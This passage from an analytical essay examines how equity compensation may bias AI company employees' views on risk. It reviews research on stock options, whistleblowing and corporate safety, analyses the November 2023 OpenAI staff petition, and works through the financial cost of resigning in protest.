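| Motivated reasoning | The same people's private estimates of risk fall as their stakes grow | They have learned reassuring things at work |
| Pressure from colleagues | Staff express more concern anonymously than under their own names | They fear managers or public abuse |
| Selection | Recruits worry less than candidates who declined, before they own any equity | The company's mission attracts like-minded people |
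| Leaders' stakes | Leaders become readier to pause after selling or giving away shares | They have also received new evidence of danger |
| Deadlines | Releases cluster before sale dates and pauses come after them | Companies time their sales to follow good news |
| Options | People with high exercise prices favour riskier plans than shareholders do | Recent recruits are younger and bolder |

Anthropic's share price allows a useful comparison for the first row. Grants made in March 2025 and the summer of 2026 with the same initial value had grown to very different sums by the listing. Researchers could anonymously survey both groups of recipients about the same risks. Early recruits may differ from later ones in other ways, so surveying the same people before and after they sold most of their shares would be even better.

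*Pacing the Frontier*, a statement in which staff of several AI companies asked for the means to slow the whole industry, offers a little evidence on pressure from colleagues. A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved on 28 July shows 1,134 signatories, of whom 267, just under a quarter, withheld their names. Some may have worried about how colleagues would react, but the list doesn't give their reasons. The signatories may also have given up nothing by signing, because the statement asked only for the option of a coordinated slowdown. Asking them whether their own company should pause while its rivals carried on would be a harder test of whether equity affects their judgement.

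## What has research on other industries found?

Researchers have studied equity pay for decades at banks, drug makers, manufacturers and other listed companies. Most of their work concerns chief executives, because American listed companies must publish what their top executives earn but not what each of their other employees earns. Much of it also rests on correlations, which are hard to interpret because a company that pays in options may differ in many other ways from one that doesn't. The more convincing studies therefore use an outside event, such as a new accounting rule, that changed people's equity for reasons unrelated to their conduct.

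### Do options keep staff quiet?

In *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016) tested whether companies that misreport their finances use options to discourage ordinary employees from exposing them. They compared 663 companies accused of misreporting in 784 cases between 1996 and 2011 with companies that faced no such allegation, according to Athens CEO's *New Research from Columbia Business School Explains Why There Are So Few Whistle-blowers* (2016). During the alleged misreporting, the accused companies gave staff below the top executives options over an average of 2.49 per cent of company shares, compared with 1.62 per cent at the other companies. Accused companies that avoided a whistleblower had granted 2.44 per cent, compared with 1.37 per cent at those that faced one.

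Employees with equity have a financial motive to stay silent about fraud, because false accounts usually prop up the share price and exposing them brings it down. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) reports that share prices fell by an average of 20 per cent in the two days around the exposure of a fraud. Recently granted options would lose a larger percentage of their value.

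But the correlation Call and colleagues found doesn't establish that the options caused employees to stay silent. In a published discussion of their paper, Sloan (2016) called the evidence "largely circumstantial" and asked for research that could rule out other explanations. For instance, a company with an inflated share price may grant more options because recruits find them attractive, and contented staff may have less reason to report anything.

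An employee with proof of fraud can also move the share price far more than the AI employee whose dissent cost her $150. One set of forged invoices can bring down a company, while one researcher's opinion that a model is dangerous usually doesn't even delay the model. The result is therefore most relevant to AI staff who know of something concealed, such as an undisclosed incident or a falsified safety test.

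Dyck and colleagues traced who had exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. The companies themselves exposed about a third. Employees exposed 17 per cent of the rest, more than auditors (10 per cent) or the US securities regulator (7 per cent).

Rewards made a large difference to whether employees reported fraud. When a company defrauds the US government, a whistleblower can collect 15 to 30 per cent of what the government recovers. In healthcare, where companies earn much of their revenue from the government, employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds, against 14 per cent in other industries. The gap remained after adjusting for regulation and for how hierarchical each industry was. This is good evidence that money affects whether ordinary employees speak up, though it concerns a reward for reporting rather than a loss on their shares.

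The same researchers also ran a small test of whether equity makes people more likely to expose fraud. In theory, people with money in a company should watch over it, so the researchers added employees with sizeable option holdings to a group of investors, analysts and auditors. The enlarged group was still no more likely than others to expose fraud. But the researchers counted holdings as sizeable if they averaged more than $6,699 per employee, and the average Anthropic award is over 6,000 times that amount.

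Retaliation may discourage whistleblowers more than any fall in the share price. Among employees who exposed a fraud under their own names, 82 per cent said the company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties. The 1 per cent chance of dismissal in the earlier example would be much too low for them. At a 50 per cent chance, an employee with $2 million of unvested equity would have an expected loss of $1 million. These data exclude employees who knew of a fraud and kept quiet, who may have expected even worse retaliation.

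### When the equity vests, and what form it takes

Call and colleagues could not see when employees' options vested. Scheetz, Wall and Wilson varied the vesting date in an experiment with 211 participants, reported in *How stock options influence whistleblowing intentions*, a working paper still under revision. They told some participants that their options would vest soon and others that vesting was far off. They also varied whether the share price was above the exercise price, which would make the options worth exercising, or below it.

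Participants whose options were about to vest were more willing to report a fraud if the options were worth something. When vesting was far off, participants were more willing to report if the options were worthless. The researchers suggest that someone about to receive money wants to stop the damage before it grows, while someone with nothing at stake is freer to think about right and wrong. The first result might also reflect plans to sell, since half of the participants who held options in real life said that on discovering a fraud they would sell their stock if they could, which would be illegal insider trading.

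People may act differently at work than they say they would in an experiment. But if the result holds, the rules on selling equity matter as well as the amount. Most Anthropic employees will soon have to commit to their sales in advance, so an employee who discovers a danger can't readily sell first and speak afterwards. She has to speak up and accept the loss, or hope that others fix the problem quietly.

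The form of the equity may matter too. An experiment by Rose, Brink and Norman (2018), which Scheetz and colleagues summarise, found that people with stock they were free to sell were less willing to report wrongdoing than people with restricted stock. Holders of restricted stock can't sell before a hidden problem surfaces, so they have more reason to want it dealt with.

Research in China also found that employee ownership discouraged misconduct. *Do Non-Executive Employees Matter in Curbing Corporate Financial Fraud* (Wu, Cao and Zhang, 2023) studied companies that introduced employee share plans at different times. Its difference-in-differences method compared the change in fraud at companies that adopted a plan with the change over the same period at companies that hadn't. Fraud fell significantly after adoption. This is stronger evidence of causation than a simple comparison, but companies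 choose when to start a share plan, and new managers might start one as part of a broader effort to clean up the company.

In contrast, *Rank and File Equity Compensation and Earnings Management* (Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western, 2019) found that companies manipulated their profits more when ordinary staff received more options. They did this by changing how the business ran, for instance by postponing spending, rather than by changing the bookkeeping. The link was weaker where auditors and other outsiders watched the company closely. This too is a correlation, but it is closer to the worry about AI companies than fraud is, because it involves decisions that are usually legal, as is releasing a model this quarter instead of next.

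### Recalls and injuries

Some research on executives deals with physical harm to customers. Adam Wowak, Michael Mannor and Kaitlin Wowak (2015) studied 386 chief executives of American companies that made food, personal care products, drugs or medical devices between 2004 and 2011. They calculated options as a share of each executive's pay over two years and counted the company's product recalls in the following year (Gilroy 2015, *Throwing caution to the wind*). They included only recalls of products that could cause death, serious harm or temporary health problems, according to Morgenson (2015) in *Safety Suffers as Stock Options Propel Executive Pay Packages*.

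Companies whose chief executives received more of their pay in options were more likely to have a recall, and had more of them. An increase in options from 25 to 75 per cent of pay was associated with a 35 per cent higher probability of a recall, according to a press summary quoted in Strategic CSR's *Stock options* (2016). If that is a relative increase, a 10 per cent chance of a recall would rise to 13.5 per cent. The pay came first, so the recalls can't have caused it. But a board that wants many new products quickly may both pay in options and accept more mistakes, which could explain the link without the options causing the recalls.

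Gilroy reports that options had almost no effect on chief executives who had founded their companies, and a weaker effect on those who had been in the job for a long time. The researchers thought founders might care more about protecting the company than about a large payout. Founders with huge shareholdings run or help run both Anthropic and OpenAI, so the result counts against the simplest version of the argument that leaders' stakes push AI companies to go faster. The result doesn't rule out such an effect, because the study examined options and not plain shares, which make up most of those founders' wealth.

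Chircop, Tarsalewska and Trzeciakiewicz (2024), in *CEO Risk Taking Equity Incentives and Workplace Misconduct*, compared chief executives' equity incentives with their companies' violations of workplace rules, such as those on health and safety or wages. They measured the incentives by vega, the amount by which an executive's wealth rises when the share price becomes more volatile. Plain shares have a vega of about zero, while options with an exercise price near the current share price have a high one. In 17,831 yearly observations of 1,916 American companies between 2000 and 2018, a one-standard-deviation rise in vega was associated with 6.7 per cent more violations. The average company had 0.406 violations a year, so the increase amounts to about one more violation per company every 37 years.

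To test for causation, Chircop and colleagues used a 2005 accounting rule that made companies count options as an expense. Companies then granted fewer options, and violations fell. The researchers also found that the incentive seemed to work in two ways: companies with high-vega chief executives spent less on safety and gave their employees more work.

Options for ordinary staff appear to have the opposite effect. In *Rank-and-File Employee Stock Options and Workplace Safety* (2025), O'Sullivan and colleagues found that these options reduce injuries at work. They attribute this to lower staff turnover and better cooperation, and their further tests ruled out the possibility that employees with options had simply stopped reporting hazards. They, too, relied partly on the 2005 accounting rule to show causation. Because the rule led companies to cut options for executives and staff at about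 the same time, each study has to separate one group's incentives from the other's, which makes both results less secure than if the rule had affected only one group.

The two results can both be right. A chief executive who cuts the safety budget doesn't risk injury on the factory floor, while an employee who cooperates on safety protects her own body as well as her shares. AI incidents so far have mostly harmed outsiders, which puts AI staff closer to the chief executive's position. A catastrophe would threaten the staff too, but AI researchers who worry about human extinction have no earlier cases to count. They have to rely much more on judgement than factory workers, who see accidents happen and can judge from them whether the machines are becoming safer.

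### Shares make people more cautious than options do

Equity doesn't push everyone towards risk, and the pattern is clearest in studies that separate shares from options. Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2006) found that chief executives with a higher vega, meaning their wealth rises more when the share price becomes more volatile, borrowed more, put more money into research and put less into property and equipment. They got mixed results for delta, which measures how much an executive's wealth rises with the share price. As Chircop and colleagues note, delta can encourage or discourage risk-taking. It rewards a manager for profitable gambles, but it also exposes more of her wealth to a bad outcome, which most people dislike.

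Researchers still dispute whether options cause the risk-taking. Hayes, Lemmon and Qiu (2012) found little evidence that companies became more cautious when they cut executives' options after the 2005 accounting rule. Other researchers studying the same rule did find changes. Bakke and colleagues (2016), for example, found that oil and gas companies insured themselves more heavily against price swings.

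Bova, Kolev and colleagues (2015), in *Non-Executive Employee Ownership and Corporate Risk*, found that companies took less risk when employees below executive level held more stock. They concluded that these employees have a strong reason to reduce risk and some power to do it. Lepetit, Tran and Tran (2023) found that European banks took less risk between 2005 and 2019 when executives or other staff owned more of the bank, although the effect depended on how able and motivated the employees were to take risks. Both findings are correlations, which might arise because cautious companies prefer to pay in stock or because cautious people prefer to work at companies that do.

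Staff options seem to encourage bolder work. *Non-executive employee stock options and corporate innovation* (Chang, Fu and colleagues, 2015) found that companies innovated more when they gave options to ordinary employees. The effect came mainly from the incentive to take risks, and it was stronger when the options lasted longer, when most of the staff had them, and when employees were less able to leave the effort to others. The last finding fits the objection that one employee can hardly move the share price of a large company, but it suggests the objection is weaker in a small research group whose work matters a great deal to the company.

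Anthropic's staff mostly hold RSUs or old options that behave like shares, so by this evidence their equity should make them somewhat more careful with the company's money. But these studies measure risk to the company, such as volatile returns, heavy debt or large bets on research. A shareholder may think it safer to release a model with a small chance of harming a great many outsiders than to lose customers to a rival.

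### Bank executives before 2008

Bank leaders had fortunes at stake before the financial crisis, and their banks still took risks that ended in disaster. In *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (2011), Fahlenbrach and Stulz studied about a hundred American banks. They found no evidence that banks did better in the crisis if their chief executives' wealth was more closely tied to shareholders' returns, and some evidence that those banks did worse. The chief executives did not sell their shares before the crash and lost very large sums. Fahlenbrach and Stulz inferred from this that the executives had not knowingly gambled with their banks, since people who saw the crash coming would have sold.

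*The Wages of Failure* (Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann, 2010) disputes the popular account that the failures of Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers ruined the banks' executives. Between 2000 and 2008, the top five executives at Bear Stearns received a total of about $1.4 billion from cash bonuses and share sales, and those at Lehman Brothers received about $1 billion. They lost a great deal on the shares they still held when the banks failed, but they had already become very rich. They could therefore have had a financial reason to take excessive risks despite these losses.

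These studies address different questions. Fahlenbrach and Stulz showed that bank executives kept a lot of their wealth in their banks, and Bebchuk and colleagues showed that executives at two failed firms had also moved a lot of wealth to where the firms' failure couldn't destroy it. Neither study could establish how the banks would have acted if they had paid their executives differently, and the two failed firms are a poor guide to the whole industry.

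Anthropic's founders each sold enough stock in the listing to be secure for life, but each still has almost all of the original holding at risk. The banking evidence gives little reason to expect that remaining stake to prevent a disaster by itself. If Fahlenbrach and Stulz are right, the bankers kept their shares because they sincerely misjudged the danger. A larger stake doesn't correct that kind of mistake, and may even encourage it through motivated reasoning.

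### Vesting dates and profit forecasts

*Equity Vesting and Investment* (Edmans, Fang and Lewellen, 2017) examines how companies behave when their chief executive's equity is about to vest. In quarters when more equity vested, spending on research and on buildings and equipment grew more slowly, and the companies issued more optimistic profit guidance. The amount that vests in a quarter depends mostly on grants the board made years earlier, so it is unlikely to reflect the company's current opportunities. This makes the study stronger evidence of causation than most research on pay, though boards might still have scheduled grants with the company's long-term plans in mind.

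Chief executives can cut a research budget, but most employees can't. Investors in AI companies expect heavy spending and rapid progress, so cutting the budget for training models might alarm them. A leader who wanted to raise the share price before a sale may therefore have more reason to bring a release forward or trim safety work that investors never see. Permission to sell matters more than vesting at these companies, so the relevant date at Anthropic is the next selling window, in early 2027.

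Financial deadlines can lead to physical harm even when nobody's equity is about to vest. Caskey and Ozel (2017) compared injury rates at companies that only just met analysts' profit forecasts with those at companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. The companies that only just met forecasts had more injuries, by 10 to 15 per cent according to the workplace-safety magazine ISHN. Managers who need a little more profit can spend less on maintenance or training, or make people work faster. The comparison can't prove that managers did this, but ordinary differences between good and bad companies don't easily explain why injuries were more common at those that only just met forecasts.

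The kind of pay may also matter. *Workplace Safety Incentives, Board Risk Oversight, and Employee Safety*, a conference paper, found that injuries were more common where executives' bonuses depended heavily on performance, and less common where executives' wealth moved closely with the share price and where part of their pay depended on safety. A bonus usually rewards one year's results, whereas shares lose value if this year's shortcuts cause trouble later.

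### Biased judgement without dishonesty

Most of these studies are based on what companies did, so they can't show whether the people involved knew they were cutting corners. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman examined that question through experiments on auditors' conflicts of interest in *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias* (2010). Volunteers read about a fictional company that was for sale, and some played auditors working for the buyer or the seller. The seller's auditors tended to value the company more highly than the buyer's auditors, although both had the same information.

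The researchers then asked for private estimates and rewarded accuracy, but the bias remained. If the volunteers had only been saying what their side wanted to hear, their private answers should have moved back towards the middle, so they seem to have believed their own valuations. Since the researchers assigned the roles, the experiment is good evidence that taking a side caused the bias. It is weaker evidence about professionals, who have training and a reputation to protect, and the sums involved were tiny.

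These experiments come closer than the other research to the situation of an AI employee deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. The evidence is ambiguous, and the employee wants to be accurate but works for one side. However, the volunteers were biased simply by having a role in a game, without owning any shares, so the experiments don't show how much bias equity adds. The volunteers also had no firm opinions about the fictional company beforehand, whereas many AI researchers had thought about catastrophe for years before they owned any equity. Someone who already expects a disaster may be harder to sway than a volunteer reading about a company for the first time.

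## What does the OpenAI staff petition of November 2023 show?

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. By Monday night nearly all of the company's employees had signed a letter threatening to leave, and on Tuesday he got his job back. Many of them had been about to sell some of their equity, and his dismissal had put the sale in doubt, so they may have signed to protect their money. Several participants have since testified about their own reasons in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and those reasons vary. The jury sided with OpenAI in May 2026 and Musk plans to appeal, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026).

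### Five days in November

Four directors of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI decided to fire Altman: Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and Ilya Sutskever, who was also the company's chief scientist. According to GeekWire's review of more than 200 court documents, they told Altman at noon Pacific time. They also published a short statement saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". They removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, from the board the same day, and he resigned from the company hours later. So did Jakub Pachocki, the head of research, and a handful of other researchers.

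Microsoft had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI but had no seat on its board. Mira Murati, the technology chief whom the board had made interim chief executive, told Microsoft the news only minutes before Altman heard it. On Saturday, Microsoft prepared a new subsidiary that could employ Altman and anyone who followed him. That weekend the directors also spoke to Anthropic about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever recalled in an October 2025 deposition that the talks ended quickly because of practical obstacles. Part of the deposition is online as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*.

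On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. That night Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that he was ready to hire Altman and key members of his team.

The staff letter began circulating on Monday. The signers told the board that they might join Altman at Microsoft unless the directors resigned and brought him and Brockman back. At 10:45 a.m. Eastern time, Fortune (2023) reported more than 500 signatures and put the staff at 700. At 6:43 p.m., Jones (2023), in *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent*, reported that more than 700 of 770 employees had signed. By the end of the day the count was 747 of 770, or 97 per cent, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Associated Press (2023) obtained a copy of the letter but could not confirm that every signature came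 from an employee.

Murati and Sutskever both signed. Sutskever had voted for the dismissal three days earlier, and he wrote publicly that he deeply regretted his part in it.

On Tuesday, Altman negotiated with the directors while texting Microsoft's executives to ask which new directors they could accept. Late that night, OpenAI announced his return. The new board would be Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and D'Angelo, the only one of the four directors to stay.

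### The share sale and Microsoft's offer

When the board fired Altman, the investment firm Thrive Capital was leading a tender offer for employees' equity at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the sale was due to close within weeks. On Saturday, Clark, Holmes and Victor reported in *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* that the deal was in doubt. According to a longer excerpt in The Loadstar, three former employees who had planned to sell said they now expected no sale or a lower price. By Monday, Jones (2023), in *Satya Nadella added $63 billion in market value for Microsoft*, was treating the sale as effectively cancelled.

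The Thrive-led tender offer resumed as soon as Altman returned. Heeter and Clark reported in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* that investors would buy up to $1 billion of equity, and conceivably more, from employees and other holders. Split evenly among 770 employees, $1 billion would be $1.3 million each, but the actual sums varied widely. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, wrote during the crisis that key employees' profit participation units were about to be worth more than $10 million.

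Staff had much more at stake than the sale. On Monday, OpenAI's operating chief, Brad Lightcap, texted Altman and Nadella that paying employees for their equity would take $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's vested units. Siegler's *Microsoft's Would-Have-Been $30B "Hackquisition" of OpenAI* relays the message from a report in The Information. The $25 billion averages about $32 million per employee, though large holders such as Brockman probably accounted for a good part of it. These figures assumed the valuation of a healthy company, so the equity could have lost most of its value if OpenAI's researchers had left.

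Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, publicly promised on Tuesday to match the pay of any OpenAI employee who joined Microsoft, according to The Hill's *Microsoft offering to match compensation for OpenAI employees threatening to resign*. Nadella later testified that this might have cost nearly $25 billion, including salaries, stock packages and the equity staff had expected to receive, according to The American Bazaar. GeekWire describes the estimate as covering pay and unvested equity, so it isn't clear what would have happened to units that had already vested. Altman returned to OpenAI before anyone had to settle the terms.

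### Did they sign for the money?

If money drove the signatures, employees should have signed even if they thought little of Altman, and at least one apparently did. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip*, which relays interviews by Business Insider, quotes an unnamed employee as saying that Altman was "not the best CEO" but that "millions and millions of dollars and equity are at stake". A former employee still in touch with staff called the threat to leave "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked". These remarks come from only two unnamed people, one of whom had already left, and the company had 770 employees.

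The money explanation also predicts that people with small stakes would have been less eager to sign. This is hard to test because almost everyone signed. But OpenAI kept its twelve-month vesting cliff until 2025, so employees hired after the launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 had no vested equity to sell to Thrive. At most 23 employees did not sign, so nearly all of these newcomers must have signed. They can't have done so to protect their own place in that month's sale, though they may have wanted to protect equity they expected to earn later.

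Microsoft's public promise to match pay can't explain most of the signatures either, because Scott made it after 747 people had signed. Some signers may have heard about it privately before then. Salesforce had also offered on Monday to match the cash and equity of people who left OpenAI, so a sought-after researcher could reasonably expect a company to make up her losses.

The later signers could have had a financial reason to sign, whatever they thought of the board. The employee in the earlier example expected to lose only $150 by dissenting alone. But in November 2023 her colleagues were threatening to leave together, which would have destroyed most of the company's value. If she expected most of them to go, her equity would become nearly worthless whether she signed or not, and she would be better off joining them at Microsoft. This was also true for a colleague who privately agreed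 with the board, so signatures added after the first few hundred are weak evidence of what the signers thought of Altman.

### Loyalty and the missing explanation

The best evidence for loyalty to Altman is that some employees acted before anyone had offered jobs or money. Pachocki and the other researchers resigned on Friday night, before Microsoft had made any offer. Scott wrote to colleagues that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had contacted Altman and Brockman, "expressing loyalty to them, and saying they will resign". The resignations are stronger evidence than the petition because those who resigned risked losing their unvested equity, whereas people who signed on Monday only threatened to leave.

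Loyalty is a much weaker explanation for why Murati signed the letter demanding Altman's return. Sutskever had compiled a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", and he said in his deposition that most or all of its screenshots came from Murati. In 2026 she testified that Altman had been "creating chaos" and had at times deceived her and others, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026).

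Many employees may have had no reason to believe the board. Its statement named no incident, and OpenAI declined to explain what Altman had been less than candid about. Victor, Palazzolo and colleagues reported in *Before OpenAI Ousted Altman, Employees Disagreed Over AI ‘Safety’* that staff questioned Sutskever at a meeting on the afternoon of the firing. Nadella testified that he "never got clarity" about the reasons for the firing, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*.

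Toner gave a fuller account later, in a 2024 podcast and then in testimony that the jury saw in 2026. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that she said there was "no one single cause" but a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. A pattern like that is hard to convey in a few lines, and employees who had always found Altman straightforward had nothing to weigh against their own experience.

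The board does not seem to have prepared for this. Sutskever said that the process was rushed because the directors were inexperienced, and that he had not spoken to several of the people whose experiences he described in the memo. During the deposition, a lawyer read him a line from a 2025 article by the journalist Keach Hagey, which said he had expected employees to cheer. Sutskever replied that he had not expected them "to feel strongly either way".

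The board's silence about why it fired Altman does not fully explain why staff signed, because Sutskever and Murati knew the evidence against him better than almost anyone and both signed. The silence may still have been decisive for hundreds of others, who had seen none of that evidence.

### Fear of collapse and pressure from colleagues

Sutskever has given a different reason for his own reversal. "I felt that had I not done this, the company would be destroyed," he testified, according to Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI's Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case*. His opinion of Altman's conduct had not changed, so fear that OpenAI would collapse explains his reversal better than loyalty does. The same fear could explain Murati's signature.

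For someone with a large stake, however, the company's collapse would also have been a financial disaster. In the deposition, Musk's lawyer asked Sutskever whether he had worried that weekend about losing his equity. "I was not concerned," he replied, and his own lawyer stopped him from saying what it was worth. Lightcap's two totals imply that Sutskever had about $4 billion in vested units. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that he later testified that his stake was worth about $7 billion in May 2026. OpenAI's valuation had risen almost tenfold by then, so he must have sold some of his units, lost part of his share through new investment or the 2025 restructuring, or never had quite as much as Lightcap's totals suggest.

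His denial is weak evidence by itself because of the risk of motivated reasoning. His vote on Friday is better evidence, since a man intent on protecting $4 billion would probably not have removed the chief executive a few weeks before a share sale. But he had not expected staff to mind much, and he testified that he was at first unaware of Microsoft's plan to absorb them. He may therefore have thought his fortune was safe when he voted, and realized by Monday that it was at risk.

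Pressure to sign is harder to document. Fortune had counted more than 500 signatures by 7:45 a.m. in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based, so the organisers must have reached many people overnight or at dawn. That makes reports of late-night calls plausible, although the calls could as easily have been friendly warnings as demands. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley testified that the directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". Her evidence is secondhand, and she described attempts to win employees over without mentioning threats or the letter.

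The last signers could have felt pressure even if nobody threatened them. With more than 700 names on the list, colleagues could easily work out who hadn't signed, and anyone who hadn't might soon be asking Altman for a job. Such pressure would explain the surge in signatures, but so would people who already agreed with the letter waking up, reading it and signing.

### Was the board destroying the mission?

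The signers told the directors that removing Altman and Brockman had "undermined our mission and our company", and they cited OpenAI's influence on AI safety and governance around the world. OpenAI's stated mission was to make sure that highly capable AI benefited humanity. Employees who took that mission seriously could object to the board's decision without caring about Altman or their own equity.

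Employees who signed the petition could argue that other companies were going to develop powerful AI whatever happened to OpenAI. On this view, the nonprofit could influence how that went because it employed many of the best researchers, and it would lose most of that influence if they left. Many would go to Microsoft, an ordinary commercial company that already had extensive rights to OpenAI's technology. The board would then have authority over a company with few staff, while the work continued under people with no duty to humanity. Even an employee who thought Altman was dishonest could prefer his return to that outcome.

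Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, reasoned in much this way. Her team, the readiness team, studied the risks of highly capable AI. She told the jury in 2026 that she signed only because she feared employees would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought even less likely to be devoted to safety. Musk's lawyers had called her as a witness against OpenAI, so she had no obvious reason to flatter the company. When OpenAI dissolved her team in late 2024 and offered its members other jobs, she left because she saw no way to do the work she cared about. Her account shows that a safety researcher could sign for safety reasons, but not how many other signers thought as she did.

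OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with the mission. According to Sutskever's deposition, Toner brought the disagreement into the open by replying that it would be consistent. Her position makes sense for a nonprofit with a duty to humanity, because its board must be willing to lose the company if the company becomes harmful. But to employees who thought OpenAI was the best hope for safe AI, it would have sounded as if the directors no longer cared about the damage they did. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which Toner would be right, but that in November 2023 his answer was "definitely" no.

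Two things weaken the mission reading. The signers threatened to bring about the outcome that Campbell feared, so their plan served the mission only if the board gave in. And for anyone who believed that humanity needed OpenAI to keep existing, acting on that belief also protected their savings. That doesn't make the belief false or insincere, but motivated reasoning is hardest to detect in this situation. A choice in which the mission required staff to give up their equity would have been a clearer test, but the board never presented them with one.

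The employees who signed the petition were also not choosing between speed and caution, because nobody had proposed a slowdown. According to Fortune, unnamed sources told Bloomberg that Altman and Sutskever had disagreed about how fast to commercialise AI, and employees had argued before the firing about whether OpenAI was developing it safely enough. But the directors' sworn accounts are mainly about honesty and oversight. In one section of his memo, Sutskever accused Altman of lying to Murati about a colleague's opinion on a safety review for GPT-4 Turbo, a new model. Asked in 2025 whether the model had gone through the review, Sutskever said he didn't know.

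### What staff can do to a board

Money, loyalty, distrust of the board, fear that the company would collapse and belief in the mission were all reasons to sign, and for many employees any one of them might have been enough. Removing one, such as the share sale, might not have changed the result, so the petition can't show how much equity mattered. The testimony does rule out that everybody signed for money, or that everybody signed for the mission.

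The episode is much better evidence about employees' power. The directors had the legal authority to dismiss Altman, and no court overturned their decision. They gave way because without its staff the company would have been worth little and could have done little. Equity made it easier for the staff to act together, because the board's decision threatened hundreds of them with a large loss on the same day.

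The employees' power came partly from others. They could leave for Microsoft, which was able to pay them, supply the computers they needed and let them continue similar work. OpenAI's investors were also pressing for Altman's return, according to the South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella testified that he and his colleagues discussed 14 possible OpenAI directors. WIRED reported that they vetoed at least two, though Nadella described their input as suggestions.

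A board that wanted to halt a dangerous model on its own would risk the same response if staff expected the halt to ruin the company and a rival offered to hire them all. Staff would be more likely to accept the halt if the board could tell them what the danger was. In 2023 the directors did not give employees enough information to judge whether the dismissal was worth what they might lose, so it is still unknown how many would have signed if the board had shown them evidence of a serious danger.

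## What does it cost an employee to leave in protest?

In November 2023, OpenAI's staff threatened to leave together for Microsoft, which had promised to match their pay. Someone who resigns alone because she thinks AI companies are moving too fast is in a weaker position. She gives up her unvested equity and may find it hard to sell the rest. The employers most able to replace what she loses are mostly the ones she objects to.

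### Halfway through a four-year grant

Suppose a company grants a researcher 100,000 RSUs that vest evenly over four years. Shares are worth $10 at the time, so the grant is worth $1 million. Two years later, the share price has risen to $80 and the full grant is worth $8 million. If she resigns then, she keeps 50,000 shares worth $4 million and forfeits 50,000 unvested RSUs, also worth $4 million.

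When she joined, the half of her RSUs that she would now lose was worth $500,000, or $250,000 for each year of work. It is now worth $2 million a year. The rise in the share price has made leaving eight times as expensive, although her job and the number of RSUs haven't changed. She earns about $167,000 for each extra month she stays, so even someone who has decided to leave has a reason to wait.

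Companies can raise the cost further with retention grants, which are extra pay that vests over time to keep an employee from leaving. In August 2025, The Verge reported that OpenAI was giving about 1,000 researchers and engineers special awards, payable quarterly over two years. The awards ranged from hundreds of thousands of dollars to several million for the people rivals most wanted. If the researcher in the example got a $1 million award on those terms six months ago, she has received $250,000 and would lose the other $750,000. That would bring her total loss to $4.75 million before tax, or $2.85 million after tax at an assumed rate of 40 per cent.

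An employee's next job may make up for some of what she loses by leaving. Another frontier AI company might offer her a large new equity grant, while a university or a charity could not. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, refuses to enforce most agreements not to work for a competitor, so the law rarely prevents a move between companies there. Britain allows such agreements within limits, and Google DeepMind has reportedly kept some departing researchers there on paid leave for up to a year. That restriction matters less to someone leaving in protest, who may not want to work for a rival anyway.

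Options can also make it expensive to keep equity that has already vested. At the $5 value used in the earlier example, the same $1 million would have bought 200,000 options with an exercise price of $10, of which 100,000 have now vested. Many companies give leavers about 90 days to exercise vested options before they expire. To exercise hers, she would have to pay the company $1 million and, if the options are the ordinary non-qualified kind, $2.8 million in tax on the $7 million difference between the exercise price and the shares' current value. She would need $3.8 million in cash to get $8 million of shares that she may not be able to sell for years. She would also lose any vested options she couldn't afford to exercise. Tax-favoured incentive options lose their tax advantage if the holder exercises them more than three months after leaving.

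A company can reduce this problem by giving departing employees more time to exercise their options, and the rules differ between plans. Before the listing, Aspiriant advised Anthropic's staff to find out whether they could exercise vested options while the company was still private. A listing also reduces the problem, because holders can sell some shares to pay the tax once the lock-up allows it.

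People who leave a private company also need its permission to sell their shares. Anthropic's 2025 buyback excluded former employees who had worked there for less than two years, whereas its listing let former staff sell from the first day. Ho, the former OpenAI researcher who described chip suppliers as the main winners of the AI race, worried about his vested equity even though he had left to start a company and not in protest. He told Fortune in July 2026 that it was a "huge proportion" of his net worth and that he was "stressing about what's going to happen to it". He suspected that most of his former colleagues didn't think much about theirs.

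### Leaving in the first year

A new recruit has less to lose than someone whose grant has risen eightfold in value, but if she leaves before a vesting cliff, she loses all the equity she has worked for so far. The table shows how much a recruit with a $4.8 million grant would keep if she left, assuming the grant vests monthly after any cliff and the share price stays the same.

| Time worked | 12-month cliff | 6-month cliff | No cliff |
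|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | $0 | $0 | $400,000 |
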